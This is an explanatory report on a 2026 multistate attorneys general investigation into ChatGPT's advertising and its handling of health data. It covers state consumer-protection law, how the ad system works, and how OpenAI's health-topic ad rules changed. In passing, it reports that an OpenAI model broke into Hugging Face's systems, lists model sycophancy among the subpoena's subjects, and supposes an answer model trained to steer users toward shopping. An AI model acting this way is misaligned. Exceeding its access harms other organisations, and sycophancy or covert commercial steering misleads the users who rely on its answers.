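# ChatGPT advertising, user data and health data: the 2026 investigation by US state attorneys general

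## The June 2026 subpoena and the state laws behind it

Many people ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, questions about their health. Early in 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to US users of ChatGPT's free plan and its low-cost Go plan. On June 12, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James served the company with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. The states want records on advertising and the handling of consumer and health data, among many other things.

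A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. It opens or advances an inquiry but is not an accusation. State attorneys general are their states' chief legal officers, and most are elected. They enforce state laws against misleading or unfair business conduct, and most states passed their main laws of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s. The coalition has not published a theory of what OpenAI may have done wrong, so any account of how those laws apply to ChatGPT is legal analysis, not a description of the states' case.

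### What the states asked for

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on the day the subpoena was served, and its reporters had seen the document, according to *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026). The text is not public, but *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) reprinted the Journal's list of subjects: company policies, advertising, user engagement and retention (keeping users coming back), the treatment of minors and seniors, deep learning models and their sycophancy, and the handling of consumer data and health data. Deep learning models are the trained networks that produce the chatbot's answers, and sycophancy is their tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

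Reuters got a nearly identical list, missing only sycophancy, from an unnamed source (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*). OpenAI confirmed the subpoena on Saturday, June 13. According to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, which cites the New York Times, the company acknowledged a demand for internal documents on user data, the safety of minors and advertising, among other practices. That shorter list does not include health data. The evidence that the inquiry covers health data therefore comes from the Journal's reading of the document and Reuters' source. It is decent evidence, but thinner than the evidence for advertising.

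The list of subjects also does not show how many requests concern each one, what years they cover, or whether the states connect advertising with health data. Separate requests for ad contracts and health-data policies would be routine, but a request for records on whether conversations about illness influence the choice of ads would suggest that the states suspect they do. Nobody outside the inquiry has reported which of these requests the subpoena contains.

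"We take the concerns raised by state attorneys general seriously," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the company meant to "engage constructively with their offices." The fuller statement in ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026), an Associated Press story, dealt mostly with children and people in distress. Its only remark on ads was that OpenAI had "disallowed advertising that targets kids". The quoted passages contain nothing on health data or on ads shown to adults. Miller (2026), in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*, reported that the company confirmed on Monday, June 15, that it was working with the state offices.

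The subpoena came four days after OpenAI announced, on June 8, that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering, its first sale of stock to the public. A source told Reuters that the offering could take place as early as September and value the company at up to $1 trillion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026), OpenAI would have to disclose the inquiry in its prospectus. It probably will, since companies usually list such inquiries among their risks, but the federal rule on legal proceedings may not require it. That rule covers material cases that are pending or that a government is known to be contemplating, and a subpoena alone does not clearly amount to either. No evidence has emerged that the states timed the subpoena around the offering.

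### How many states, and which

The coalition's size is the least certain of the widely repeated facts. The Next Web reported 42 attorneys general without giving a source, and the same article misdated the Journal's report by a day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) has the figure in its headline but not in its text. Reuters gave no number. The Associated Press wrote only of "several states"; it emailed a dozen attorneys general on June 13 to ask for details and had received no answer when it published. OpenAI declined to name the states.

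The figure of 42 may come from an earlier letter. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and twelve other companies to demand safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings for chatbots. Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the signers, who represented 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New York and Colorado signed, but California did not. No outlet has reported that the letter's signers became the June coalition, and the matching number could be a coincidence. If reporters did take the number from the letter, "42 states" would be wrong, because only 38 of the signers represented states.

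Reports also differ on which states are leading the investigation, though all agree that New York sent the subpoena. The New York Times, as relayed by ABA Journal, named New York and Colorado as among the leading states, while ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* named New York and California. Both could be right, since several states commonly share the lead and the Times's wording doesn't rule out others.

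Between June and early December 2026, no list of the inquiry's members became public, and no report appeared of documents handed over, a missed deadline or a dispute over the subpoena's scope. Other state actions against OpenAI that year are easy to confuse with the New York-led inquiry, but none is known to have come out of it. In August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to the company about a July incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) lists the fifteen, and New York is not among them. California served its own subpoena on cybersecurity risks, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Florida had already sued OpenAI on June 1, and eight more states sued in October.

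### How a multistate inquiry works

A multistate coalition is an agreement among attorneys general's offices, not a legal body, and each attorney general has powers only under the statutes of his or her own state. Usually a few states draft the demands, read the responses and negotiate with the company's lawyers, while the rest sign on and contribute some staff or money. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the lawyer's newsletter The Innovation Attorney, describes a single subpoena from a lead state that builds one shared record for all. This arrangement is common, though in other inquiries each state sends its own demand. The offices normally sign a confidentiality agreement so that they can share documents. The company has reasons to accept this arrangement, since it may otherwise face forty separate demands with forty deadlines.

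In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general published the full text of a subpoena to OpenAI, which shows what form such a subpoena can take. Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) concerns the July break-in, not ads or health data, but its legal basis is the state's deceptive trade practices act, the same kind of law as New York's. It contains sixteen requests, some for documents and others for written answers, such as the names of every employee who raised concerns about the safety of model testing. OpenAI must preserve anything relevant, explain what happened to lost or destroyed records, and itemize whatever it withholds as privileged. It must also produce all earlier versions of each document, including drafts. If New York's subpoena has a similar instruction, it would cover superseded drafts of OpenAI's advertising rules and privacy policies, which are likely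 to show what the company understood a promise to mean when it made or changed it.

A company that objects to a New York subpoena can ask a state court to quash it, but is unlikely to succeed. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), New York's highest court required only that the documents bear a reasonable relation to the matter under investigation and to a public interest. A judge should quash the subpoena if it obviously cannot turn up anything legitimate or if the material is utterly irrelevant. If a company refuses to comply, the attorney general must seek a court order. Either route would normally leave a public court file. No such file has come to light, which weakly suggests that OpenAI and the states have been negotiating the subpoena's scope, as most companies do. The lack of public information about the documents themselves is normal, because New York's freedom-of-information law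 lets an agency withhold records gathered for law enforcement when their release would interfere with an investigation.

Such inquiries can end in several ways. The states may drop the matter, often without announcing it. They may settle, in which case each state typically files its own copy of the agreement in its own courts; New York can also accept a written undertaking to stop a practice, called an assurance of discontinuance, without suing. Or they may sue, together or separately. The eight states that sued in October filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found from large identical passages in the complaints that the states had coordinated and used the same counsel. The largest recent precedent is the $18 billion settlement that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to in August 2026 over child-safety claims by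 nearly every state, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026).

### New York's two statutes

Press accounts do not identify the statutes James cited. Her office usually bases consumer investigations on two statutes, both of which let it issue subpoenas before any lawsuit.

Executive Law 63(12) dates from 1956 and applies to "repeated" or "persistent" fraud or illegality in carrying on a business. Conduct is repeated if it affects more than one person, so a single misleading sentence on a widely read web page can qualify. Fraud includes deception, misrepresentation, concealment and false promises, and New York courts have asked whether the conduct has the capacity or tendency to deceive, without requiring proof of intent. Illegality covers violations of other laws, including federal ones. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the conduct and to order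 restitution and damages. The time limit is six years, which includes the whole period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

General Business Law 349 is New York's UDAP statute, a type of state law against unfair or deceptive acts and practices in trade that the attorney general enforces. It prohibited only deceptive acts until the FAIR Business Practices Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, added unfair and abusive acts from mid-February 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce the added parts. ChatGPT's ads also began in early 2026, so the amended law covers almost the whole period in which the product has carried them. For OpenAI's earlier handling of health data, New York would have to rely on the ban on deceptive acts or on section 63(12).

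### Deception, and why it needs no leak

Most states define a deceptive practice roughly as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, did in a 1983 policy statement. Under that definition, a representation, omission or practice directed at consumers is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. New York's highest court adopted a very similar test for section 349 in *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995).

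For example, a dealer might advertise a used car as having had "one careful owner" when it spent three years in a rental fleet. The advertisement is the representation. It is misleading because an ordinary buyer would take it to mean a private driver, and it is material because a car's history affects what people will pay. A rental company is, strictly, one owner, but that does not excuse the claim, because courts judge the overall impression rather than the literal meaning. The claim would still be deceptive if the salesman believed it or the car ran perfectly.

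The same reasoning explains why an attorney general can bring a deception claim over personal data without proving that any data leaked. Suppose a company promises not to use a certain kind of conversation to choose ads, then uses it anyway, entirely inside its own systems. The promise was false, and it was material if people wrote more freely because of it or chose the service over another. The state has to prove what the company promised, how the system actually worked, and that the difference would matter to a reasonable user. Internal documents are relevant to all three, which is a good reason to begin with a subpoena. A leak would add to the case and might bring in laws on data security and breach notification.

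A consumer who sues under section 349 must show an injury, and in federal court the Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) requires concrete harm to each person who claims damages. An attorney general who sues in state court under a UDAP statute generally faces neither requirement. The Innovation Attorney writes broadly that these statutes do not require proof of actual harm to any specific consumer, which is correct for deception claims.

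Such claims are not necessarily easy to win. An assurance that a company cares about privacy is usually too vague to be false. A clear and prominent explanation can correct the impression a slogan would otherwise leave, although courts and the FTC have long been sceptical of corrections buried in documents few people read. A company may also change its future practices if it tells users plainly. Much therefore depends on the exact wording and date of each promise.

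### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if no one said anything untrue. Congress wrote the usual test for unfairness into the FTC's statute in 1994, and New York's amendment closely follows it. Under that test, the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A few states, including Connecticut, still use an older, looser test that also considers whether the conduct offends public policy or is unethical.

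The FTC's case against the pest-control company Orkin is a textbook example of unfairness. Orkin's termite-protection contracts fixed the annual fee for as long as the customer kept renewing, but in 1980 the company raised the fee for more than 200,000 households. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of unfairness in 1988. The injury was small for each household but came to over $7 million in all. Customers could not have avoided it, since nothing in the contracts warned them that the fee might rise, and they got no better service in return.

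Injury is the difficult element of an unfairness claim over health data and advertising. The FTC's 1980 policy statement focused mainly on money and physical safety, and treated emotional harm as ordinarily insufficient. On that reading, a person who sees an unwelcome ad after describing an illness has suffered little injury that the law recognizes. A federal court in Idaho took a wider view in 2024, when it let the FTC proceed against Kochava, a company that sells location data, on the theory that an invasion of privacy can itself be a substantial injury. State courts can follow either approach. The parties would also dispute whether users could avoid the injury. OpenAI could argue that users can pay for a plan without ads, change their settings or keep their symptoms to themselves, and a state could reply that people cannot avoid a use of data that they do not know about. Deception looks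 like the simpler claim where OpenAI made a definite promise that can be tested, and unfairness matters more where it made none.

### Privacy acts and consumer health data acts

About twenty states have also passed general privacy acts, beginning with California in 2018. These give residents the right to see their personal data, have it deleted, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, whether or not a company has misled them. Targeted advertising means ads based on a person's activity across different companies' sites or services, and California calls disclosing data for this purpose "sharing". The definition generally excludes ads that a company selects solely from what a user did on its own service, so whether the opt-out applies depends largely on where the data came from and where it went. Most of the acts classify data about health conditions or diagnoses as sensitive and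 require consent to process it, while California gives people a right to limit its use. The attorneys general are the main enforcers. Colorado, reportedly one of the leaders of the inquiry, has such an act, but New York had none in force when it served the subpoena.

A smaller group of laws covers consumer health data, meaning personal information that reveals a person's health or allows someone to infer it, whoever holds it. They fill a gap in HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, which binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors but not every company that learns of an illness. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is the broadest. It requires a company to get consent before collecting more of this data than it needs to provide a service the consumer has asked for, and a separate signed authorization before selling any. Violating the act also violates the state's UDAP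 statute. Nevada has a similar act, and Connecticut added health-data rules to its general privacy act. New York's legislature passed a health-data bill in 2025, but Hochul vetoed it that December. New York, which leads the inquiry, therefore has to rely on its laws on fraud and on deceptive and unfair practices to address ChatGPT's health data, while any coalition members with health-data statutes could also bring claims under those.

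## How ChatGPT chooses an ad and what data it uses

Whether any of these laws applies to ChatGPT's ads depends on how the ad system works and what OpenAI has told users about it. Nearly all public information about how the system works comes from OpenAI's announcements, help pages and one technical post.

### Growth since January 2026

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). On January 16, 2026, the company announced that it would test ads. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles. Ads would support the company's mission by paying for wider access to AI. They would not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers and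 never sell them users' data. Users could turn off personalization, clear the data used for ads and always have some way to avoid ads altogether. OpenAI would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and would put users' trust ahead of revenue.

The US test began on February 9 for logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Go costs $8 a month. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT* reports that the test had passed $100 million in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by about the start of April. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), citing Reuters, instead reports $100 million earned in six weeks. That would imply an annual rate almost nine times as high, which fits poorly with OpenAI's later figures.

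In May OpenAI began opening Ads Manager, a website where businesses can buy ads without a salesperson. It expanded ads to eight more countries by mid-August and then to 31 in Europe. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualized ad revenue of $1 billion, tens of thousands of advertisers and availability in over 40 countries. By October 22, ads were available in 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

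ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Fewer people see ads, because subscribers to the more expensive plans and people in many countries are not shown them. Ad revenue is still small compared with OpenAI's total revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and the $14 billion loss that EMARKETER says was projected for 2026 in internal documents.

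### Who can see an ad

Even on the Free and Go tiers, ads never appear in Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory of the user. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for users, says that accounts identified as belonging to people under 18 get no ads. OpenAI identifies these accounts from the age the user gives and from a model that estimates age. The model's inputs include how long the account has existed, the usual hours of use and the general topics the user discusses.

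This promise covers only accounts, which leaves two gaps. The model will mistake some teenagers for adults, and the help page gives no error rate. People can also use ChatGPT without an account. The February test excluded them, but by May US advertisers could reach logged-out users too, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. OpenAI promises that ads shown to logged-out users are appropriate for all audiences, but a twelve-year-old who never logs in could apparently still see them.

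In April, The Next Web (2026) summarized the safeguards by saying simply that users under 18 do not see ads. If ordinary users understand OpenAI's promise the same way, a state could call the overall impression misleading even though OpenAI's sentence is accurate. OpenAI could answer that its help page mentions logged-out ads in the same paragraph as the rule on minors.

### From a question to an ad

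Suppose a woman in Ohio, on the free plan with personalization on, asks ChatGPT to plan four days in Santa Fe with two small children. (OpenAI illustrated its January announcement with a Santa Fe trip and a sample ad for desert cottages called Pueblo & Pine.) Before she types anything, OpenAI knows which plan she is on, her stated age, its own estimate of her age and roughly where she is. The owner of the cottages, who knows nothing about her, has written an ad, set a maximum bid and supplied "context hints", which are short descriptions of conversations where the ad might be useful, such as family trips to New Mexico. These hints guide the matching but do not guarantee a place in any particular conversation, according to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*.

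OpenAI explained the next steps in October 2026 in "Rethinking the ad stack around a new user journey", a post on its *Engineering* page. According to EconoTimes, software first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The software then searches an index for ads whose numbers are close to the conversation's. The search is approximate because comparing the conversation with every ad would take too long.

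Next, a language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job interprets the conversation and picks candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) calls it an orchestrator that infers what a user wants over several turns. If the woman mentioned her children three messages ago, the model can pass over an ad for an adults-only resort. Other filters score each ad's relevance and the likelihood that she will respond to it, remove duplicates, and apply the advertisers' budgets and targeting choices. At this stage, OpenAI has detailed information about her plans but the advertisers have not received any of it.

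OpenAI also checks whether the conversation may carry an ad. Under the placement rules in the November 20 version of its *Ad policies* (2026), it considers the subject, whether that subject is central to the discussion and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing mention of a sensitive subject may still allow an ad, and a fictional or educational framing does not automatically permit one. A conversation about a family holiday can easily qualify for ads, while one about the user's own serious illness should not. OpenAI calls this check the final step of its review, and EconoTimes also describes a late stage at which the system can suppress an unsuitable ad. Whenever the check takes place, software has to process a conversation to find out that it is sensitive, so automated systems process even the conversations in which ads are not allowed.

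The remaining ads enter what OpenAI calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. The company has not published its formula, but in the standard version each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. If the cottages bid $3.00 a click with a relevance of 0.9 and a hotel chain bids $4.00 with a relevance of 0.6, the scores are 2.7 and 2.4. The cottages win and pay 2.4 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.67, if she clicks. If the hotel chain had bid $5.00, it would have scored 3.0 and won despite its lower relevance.

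OpenAI has changed its description of how ChatGPT chooses among several advertisers. In February it told users that ChatGPT would first show the ad most relevant to the chat, and did not mention bids. The current help page lists both relevance and bids. The difference would probably do little to help a state's case, because few people would use ChatGPT differently if they knew that advertisers bid.

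The winning ad appears below the answer with a label, the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a description and an image. EconoTimes reports that a separate model writes a neutral introduction for it. In October OpenAI gained authority to modify headlines, resize images, translate text and change the destination link to make an ad more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). If OpenAI's software made a headline misleading, the company could hardly attribute the claim to the advertiser alone.

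### What the advertiser learns

When the ad appears on the woman's screen, the owner of the cottages sees the view count rise by one, and learns nothing more if she ignores the ad. Ads Manager shows total views, clicks, spending and conversions (purchases or other actions that follow an ad), along with average prices.

If she clicks, her browser opens the cottages' website and sends it what any website receives from a visitor, including an IP address. Advertisers can also add a fixed tag to the link so that their own analytics software can identify visitors who came from a particular ad. An owner who runs one ad for family trips and another for honeymoons, each with its own tag, can infer which of the two she was probably discussing. The click reveals something about the subject of the conversation even though OpenAI has not passed on any of its text. This hardly matters for a holiday, but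 it would matter much more for a product that only people with a particular illness buy.

If she then books a cottage, the owner may also report the booking to OpenAI, which uses such conversion data to measure and improve its ads.

Outside companies now also take part in the bidding. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported in November that advertisers were using software from Magnite and PubMatic to set budgets, place bids and upload ads, while OpenAI's system kept control of the ads. On ordinary websites, such software often sends details of the page and the visitor to many potential bidders before each ad appears. The arrangement, as The Information describes it, doesn't require OpenAI to send bidders details of a conversation, but the data that passes between the companies would be an obvious subject for a document request.

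### Past chats in the United States and Europe

Two articles published on August 31 report that OpenAI uses past chats to choose ads only if the user agrees. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that until the user opts in, ads depend on the current topic, a rough location and the type of device. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of OpenAI's privacy policy for the European Union, describes generic ads, which depend on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, and personalized ads, which also use past chats and require consent.

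The two accounts agree about Europe, but Pogorelec's would be wrong if applied to the United States. According to OpenAI, personalized ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or in Switzerland. Users there get contextual ads, which OpenAI chooses using the current conversation and basic details such as location. In the United States, OpenAI has run personalized ads since the first day of the test, when it told users that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads.

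The evidence that ad personalization is on by default in the United States is strong but indirect. OpenAI's February announcement describes the use of past chats as a normal part of matching ads and tells users that they can manage personalization, but it does not mention an opt-in. The help page shows a settings screen with both "Personalize ads" and "Past chats and memory" switched on. Techlicious drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's plans and argued that users should have to opt in because their conversations can contain sensitive information.

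| Data used to choose ads | US, personalization on | US, personalization off | EEA and Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General location | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past chats and memory | Yes, unless the user switches them off | No | Only with consent, where OpenAI offers personalized ads |
| Ads viewed, clicked or hidden | Yes | No | Only with consent, where OpenAI offers personalized ads |

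Memory consists of facts about a user that ChatGPT keeps from one conversation to the next. If the woman planning her trip once mentioned that her family is vegetarian, that fact could directly affect which ad she sees under her Santa Fe itinerary. It could also affect the ad indirectly, because OpenAI lists ChatGPT's personalized answers among the data it uses. If ChatGPT recommends a vegetarian restaurant because it remembers her diet, the recommendation becomes part of the conversation that the ad system uses. OpenAI also keeps a list of topics for each user to make ads more relevant, and users can view this list in their settings.

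### The controls and what they cost

US users who turn personalization off lose no features, but they still see ads, and OpenAI still uses the current conversation to choose them. A separate setting stops OpenAI from using past chats and memory to choose ads, but still lets it use the user's history with ads. Users can also hide or report an ad, ask why they are seeing it, and delete their ads data. OpenAI stops using deleted data for ads but may keep it on its servers for up to 30 days. Deleting ads data does not affect the user's chats.

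Users on the free plan can remove ads by paying for Plus or Pro, or by switching to an ad-free version that has fewer messages and lacks some tools, such as image generation and deep research, which compiles long reports from many web pages. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, must either move back to the free plan and use its ad-free version or upgrade to a more expensive plan.

How much these controls would help OpenAI defend against an unfairness claim depends partly on how many people know about them. OpenAI presumably has data on the share of US users who have opened the ad settings or turned personalization off, which would be useful evidence for one side or the other.

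### The promise that ads do not influence answers

OpenAI has said repeatedly since January, in much the same words, that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." This is a definite statement and very likely a material one, because people ask ChatGPT what to buy and where to stay, and they would give its advice less weight if they thought a hotel had paid for it.

According to OpenAI's technical account, the ad services, models and code are separate from the system that generates answers, so an outage on the ad side does not delay a reply. ChatGPT receives an ad only when the user selects "Ask ChatGPT" on that ad. The account therefore rules out one clear breach of the promise, in which the model that writes the answers receives ads or advertisers' names and favors them.

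Even with separate systems for ads and answers, advertising could influence the answers through training. If OpenAI rewarded its answer model during training for replies after which users tended to click on ads, the model could learn to steer conversations toward shopping without ever receiving an ad. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI does this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that users could not detect such changes because they have no access to the training data or to the details of how OpenAI adjusts its models. An attorney general can demand records of both, and the subpoena's requests about user engagement may produce some of them.

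Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's ads work, told reporters in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios. Taken literally, this is narrower than the promise to users, because an answer can also depend on OpenAI's instructions to the model and the search results it receives. Awan may only have been restating the promise loosely. Internal documents would show whether OpenAI treats the two statements as different.

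In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who have clicked on an ad talk with an agent that a business sponsors, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These agents serve their sponsors, so their replies are advertising, which makes it harder to say what counts as an answer. The promise about ChatGPT's answers stays accurate only if users can tell whether they are talking to ChatGPT or to a sponsored agent. Labels and screen design would be the main evidence of whether they can.

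A claim that OpenAI deceived users by saying ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers would fail on the public evidence alone. Proving it would require internal evidence that commercial aims affected the model or its instructions.

### The promise that chats stay private from advertisers

OpenAI's second central promise is that "we keep your conversations with ChatGPT private from advertisers". This limits what advertisers receive but doesn't rule out OpenAI using the conversations itself. As OpenAI describes its system, the promise is literally true, because the company reads the chats to choose ads but gives advertisers totals.

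Deception law looks at the overall impression, though, and OpenAI has also used shorter versions. Its February announcement ends with "conversations stay private", and the sample ad on the same page has a similar note. Someone who reads only that note might reasonably believe that nobody uses her chats for advertising. The two explanatory panels OpenAI published with the announcement give it a good answer. One lists current discussions, past chats and memory among the things that shape ads, and the other explains that advertisers never see them. A state's case would be weak if most users saw both panels before their first ad, and stronger if the panels sat behind a link that few people opened. Surveys of what users understood are common evidence in deception cases and could decide the matter.

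OpenAI's statement on the help page that advertisers receive only "aggregated, non-identifying information" about how their ads perform is harder to defend. It fits the reports in Ads Manager, but a click also brings the advertiser an individual visitor with a tag attached. OpenAI could reply that the visitor's browser sends this information, as it does with any link, and that people know clicking an ad takes them to the advertiser. That reply is persuasive for most products.

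The same page tells users that OpenAI shows ads "using information that stays within ChatGPT", which a reader could take to mean that OpenAI uses no outside data. However, the company had introduced custom audiences by August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). On other platforms, these are usually lists of known customers that an advertiser uploads. Cornelißen also found that the EU privacy policy lets OpenAI receive purchase information from advertisers and data partners and use it to make ads more relevant. If OpenAI does the same in the United States, the help page omits a data source that many users would care about.

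### Senator Markey's letter

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Altman on January 22, six days after the announcement. Markey (2026) acknowledged the planned safeguards but argued that a chatbot can exploit users' emotional attachment to it, for example by suggesting a product at a vulnerable moment. He also warned of "blurred advertising", which people do not recognize as advertising. His most specific concern was that OpenAI had promised to keep ads out of conversations on sensitive topics but had not said whether it would use those conversations to choose ads elsewhere. Markey asked whether someone who had discussed a crisis with ChatGPT might later see ads based on that exchange. The letter ended with nine questions and a deadline of February 12.

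Neither side appears to have published a written reply from OpenAI, if there was one. OpenAI has publicly addressed several of the questions. It says that it labels ads and shows them separately from answers, uses the content of conversations to personalize them, and shows them to eligible users who haven't opted out. According to a summary by Stellar Moments, Awan said on OpenAI's podcast that the company automatically detects sensitive conversations and never uses data from them to match ads.

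That would answer Markey's main concern, but OpenAI's help page does not make the same promise. The page rules out ads near sensitive topics, but it lists past chats and memory as data for personalized ads, with no exception for sensitive chats or memories. An executive's spoken assurance can still count as a representation under state law. The states could test this one by finding out whether the ad system can use a fact that ChatGPT saved to memory during a sensitive conversation. Even an accurate classifier would not rule that out if it checks whole conversations while memory stores separate facts.

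### Zoë Hitzig's criticism

According to The Next Web's summary, former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig argues that OpenAI is creating financial incentives that will eventually lead it to override its own rules, and that the danger is greater because ChatGPT holds an unprecedented archive of deeply personal conversations. Her criticism could hold even if all of OpenAI's current promises are true.

OpenAI's reply is essentially its fifth principle, that it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue. It also cites its own measurements, reporting in March that it had found no effect on consumer trust and low rates of ad dismissal, and in August that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong. It published no numbers with either statement, so outsiders cannot judge them.

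Events since February give Hitzig's prediction some support. OpenAI initially showed ads to logged-in adults below ChatGPT's answers. It now also shows them to logged-out users and while ChatGPT generates an image. In February it promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", and by August it was offering geographic targeting and custom audiences. These tools let advertisers narrow their audience, though they are compatible with the promise if OpenAI sets a large enough minimum audience. However, OpenAI has kept the ad-free option on the free plan, and none of these changes breaks the January principles as written.

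A state would have a deception claim if OpenAI changed a practice while still showing users an older promise, but it cannot sue over an incentive.

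## OpenAI's promise to keep ads away from health topics, and how it changed

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI told users that ads would not be eligible to appear "near sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" during its ad test. By late November, an academic medical center was running a cardiology campaign in ChatGPT. OpenAI still keeps ads out of many conversations about illness, but it no longer excludes health as a whole. It recorded the change on a policy page written mainly for advertisers.

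### January to March: health as an excluded topic

OpenAI repeated the sentence word for word on February 9, the day ads began, and Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* quoted most of it at the time. The February announcement added a new sentence after it: "We'll expand responsibly as safeguards mature and we learn from this test." Neither post defined "health", but an ordinary reader would probably take it to cover a sore throat, a dental appointment or a question about vitamins, as well as cancer.

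The promise limited which conversations could carry ads. OpenAI also limited who could buy them. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*, OpenAI said it was excluding health advertisers, along with those in dating, financial services and politics, "at this time". In February, then, a vitamin company could not advertise in ChatGPT at all, while a bookshop could, but not beneath a question about vitamins. OpenAI has since loosened both rules, at different times.

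At least one trade publication, AdExchanger, treated the placement rule as provisional from the start, writing in *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* that "the initial ads" would avoid sensitive topics.

OpenAI published its first full ad policies in March. The changelog at the foot of the policy page lists each revision by month but does not include the old text, so readers have to infer the March rules on health from the next entry.

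### April to June: the end of the blanket block

OpenAI wrote in the April entry that medical, legal and financial advice contexts were "no longer categorically blocked from ads by default", so the March version had presumably blocked them all. Sensitive conversations remained ineligible for ads. OpenAI described the change as "a more precise approach in some regulated-advice contexts", which is awkward for the company because it had told users in January and February that ads would avoid "regulated topics".

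Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports that, according to OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson, the company was not widely placing ads in medical conversations but might do so in limited circumstances where an ad made sense. OpenAI considered general questions about exercise or diet, for example, to be non-sensitive. If those examples are typical, the April change was modest and mostly allowed ads in conversations that people would not consider private. The published wording is broader, though, since few people would call a question about exercise "medical advice".

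Marketing Brew also compared the policy page in June with a copy archived on April 29 and found that OpenAI had added "personal health conversations" to the sensitive contexts that ads must avoid. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, Jason Snyder, privacy counsel at the NAI (an advertising-industry body that runs a self-regulatory privacy program), quotes the newer wording from the page as it stood on June 9. This quotation is the best evidence of the rules in force when New York served its subpoena three days later.

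The order of these edits could matter to a state. If OpenAI lifted the medical block in April and added personal health only in May or June, then for some weeks its published rules neither blocked medical advice nor named a user's own illness as off limits. The general exclusion of sensitive conversations would probably still have covered the most serious cases. Marketing Brew's account is also consistent with OpenAI making both edits together in the last two days of April, which would have left no gap. OpenAI's internal drafts and ad system settings would show the order, but the changelog doesn't, because none of its entries mentions the addition of personal health.

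Snyder welcomed the exclusions but criticized them as vague. The June policy barred ads from "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys" without defining either phrase. Snyder also asked whether such exclusions would survive commercial pressure as the system grew.

### July and August: health companies as advertisers

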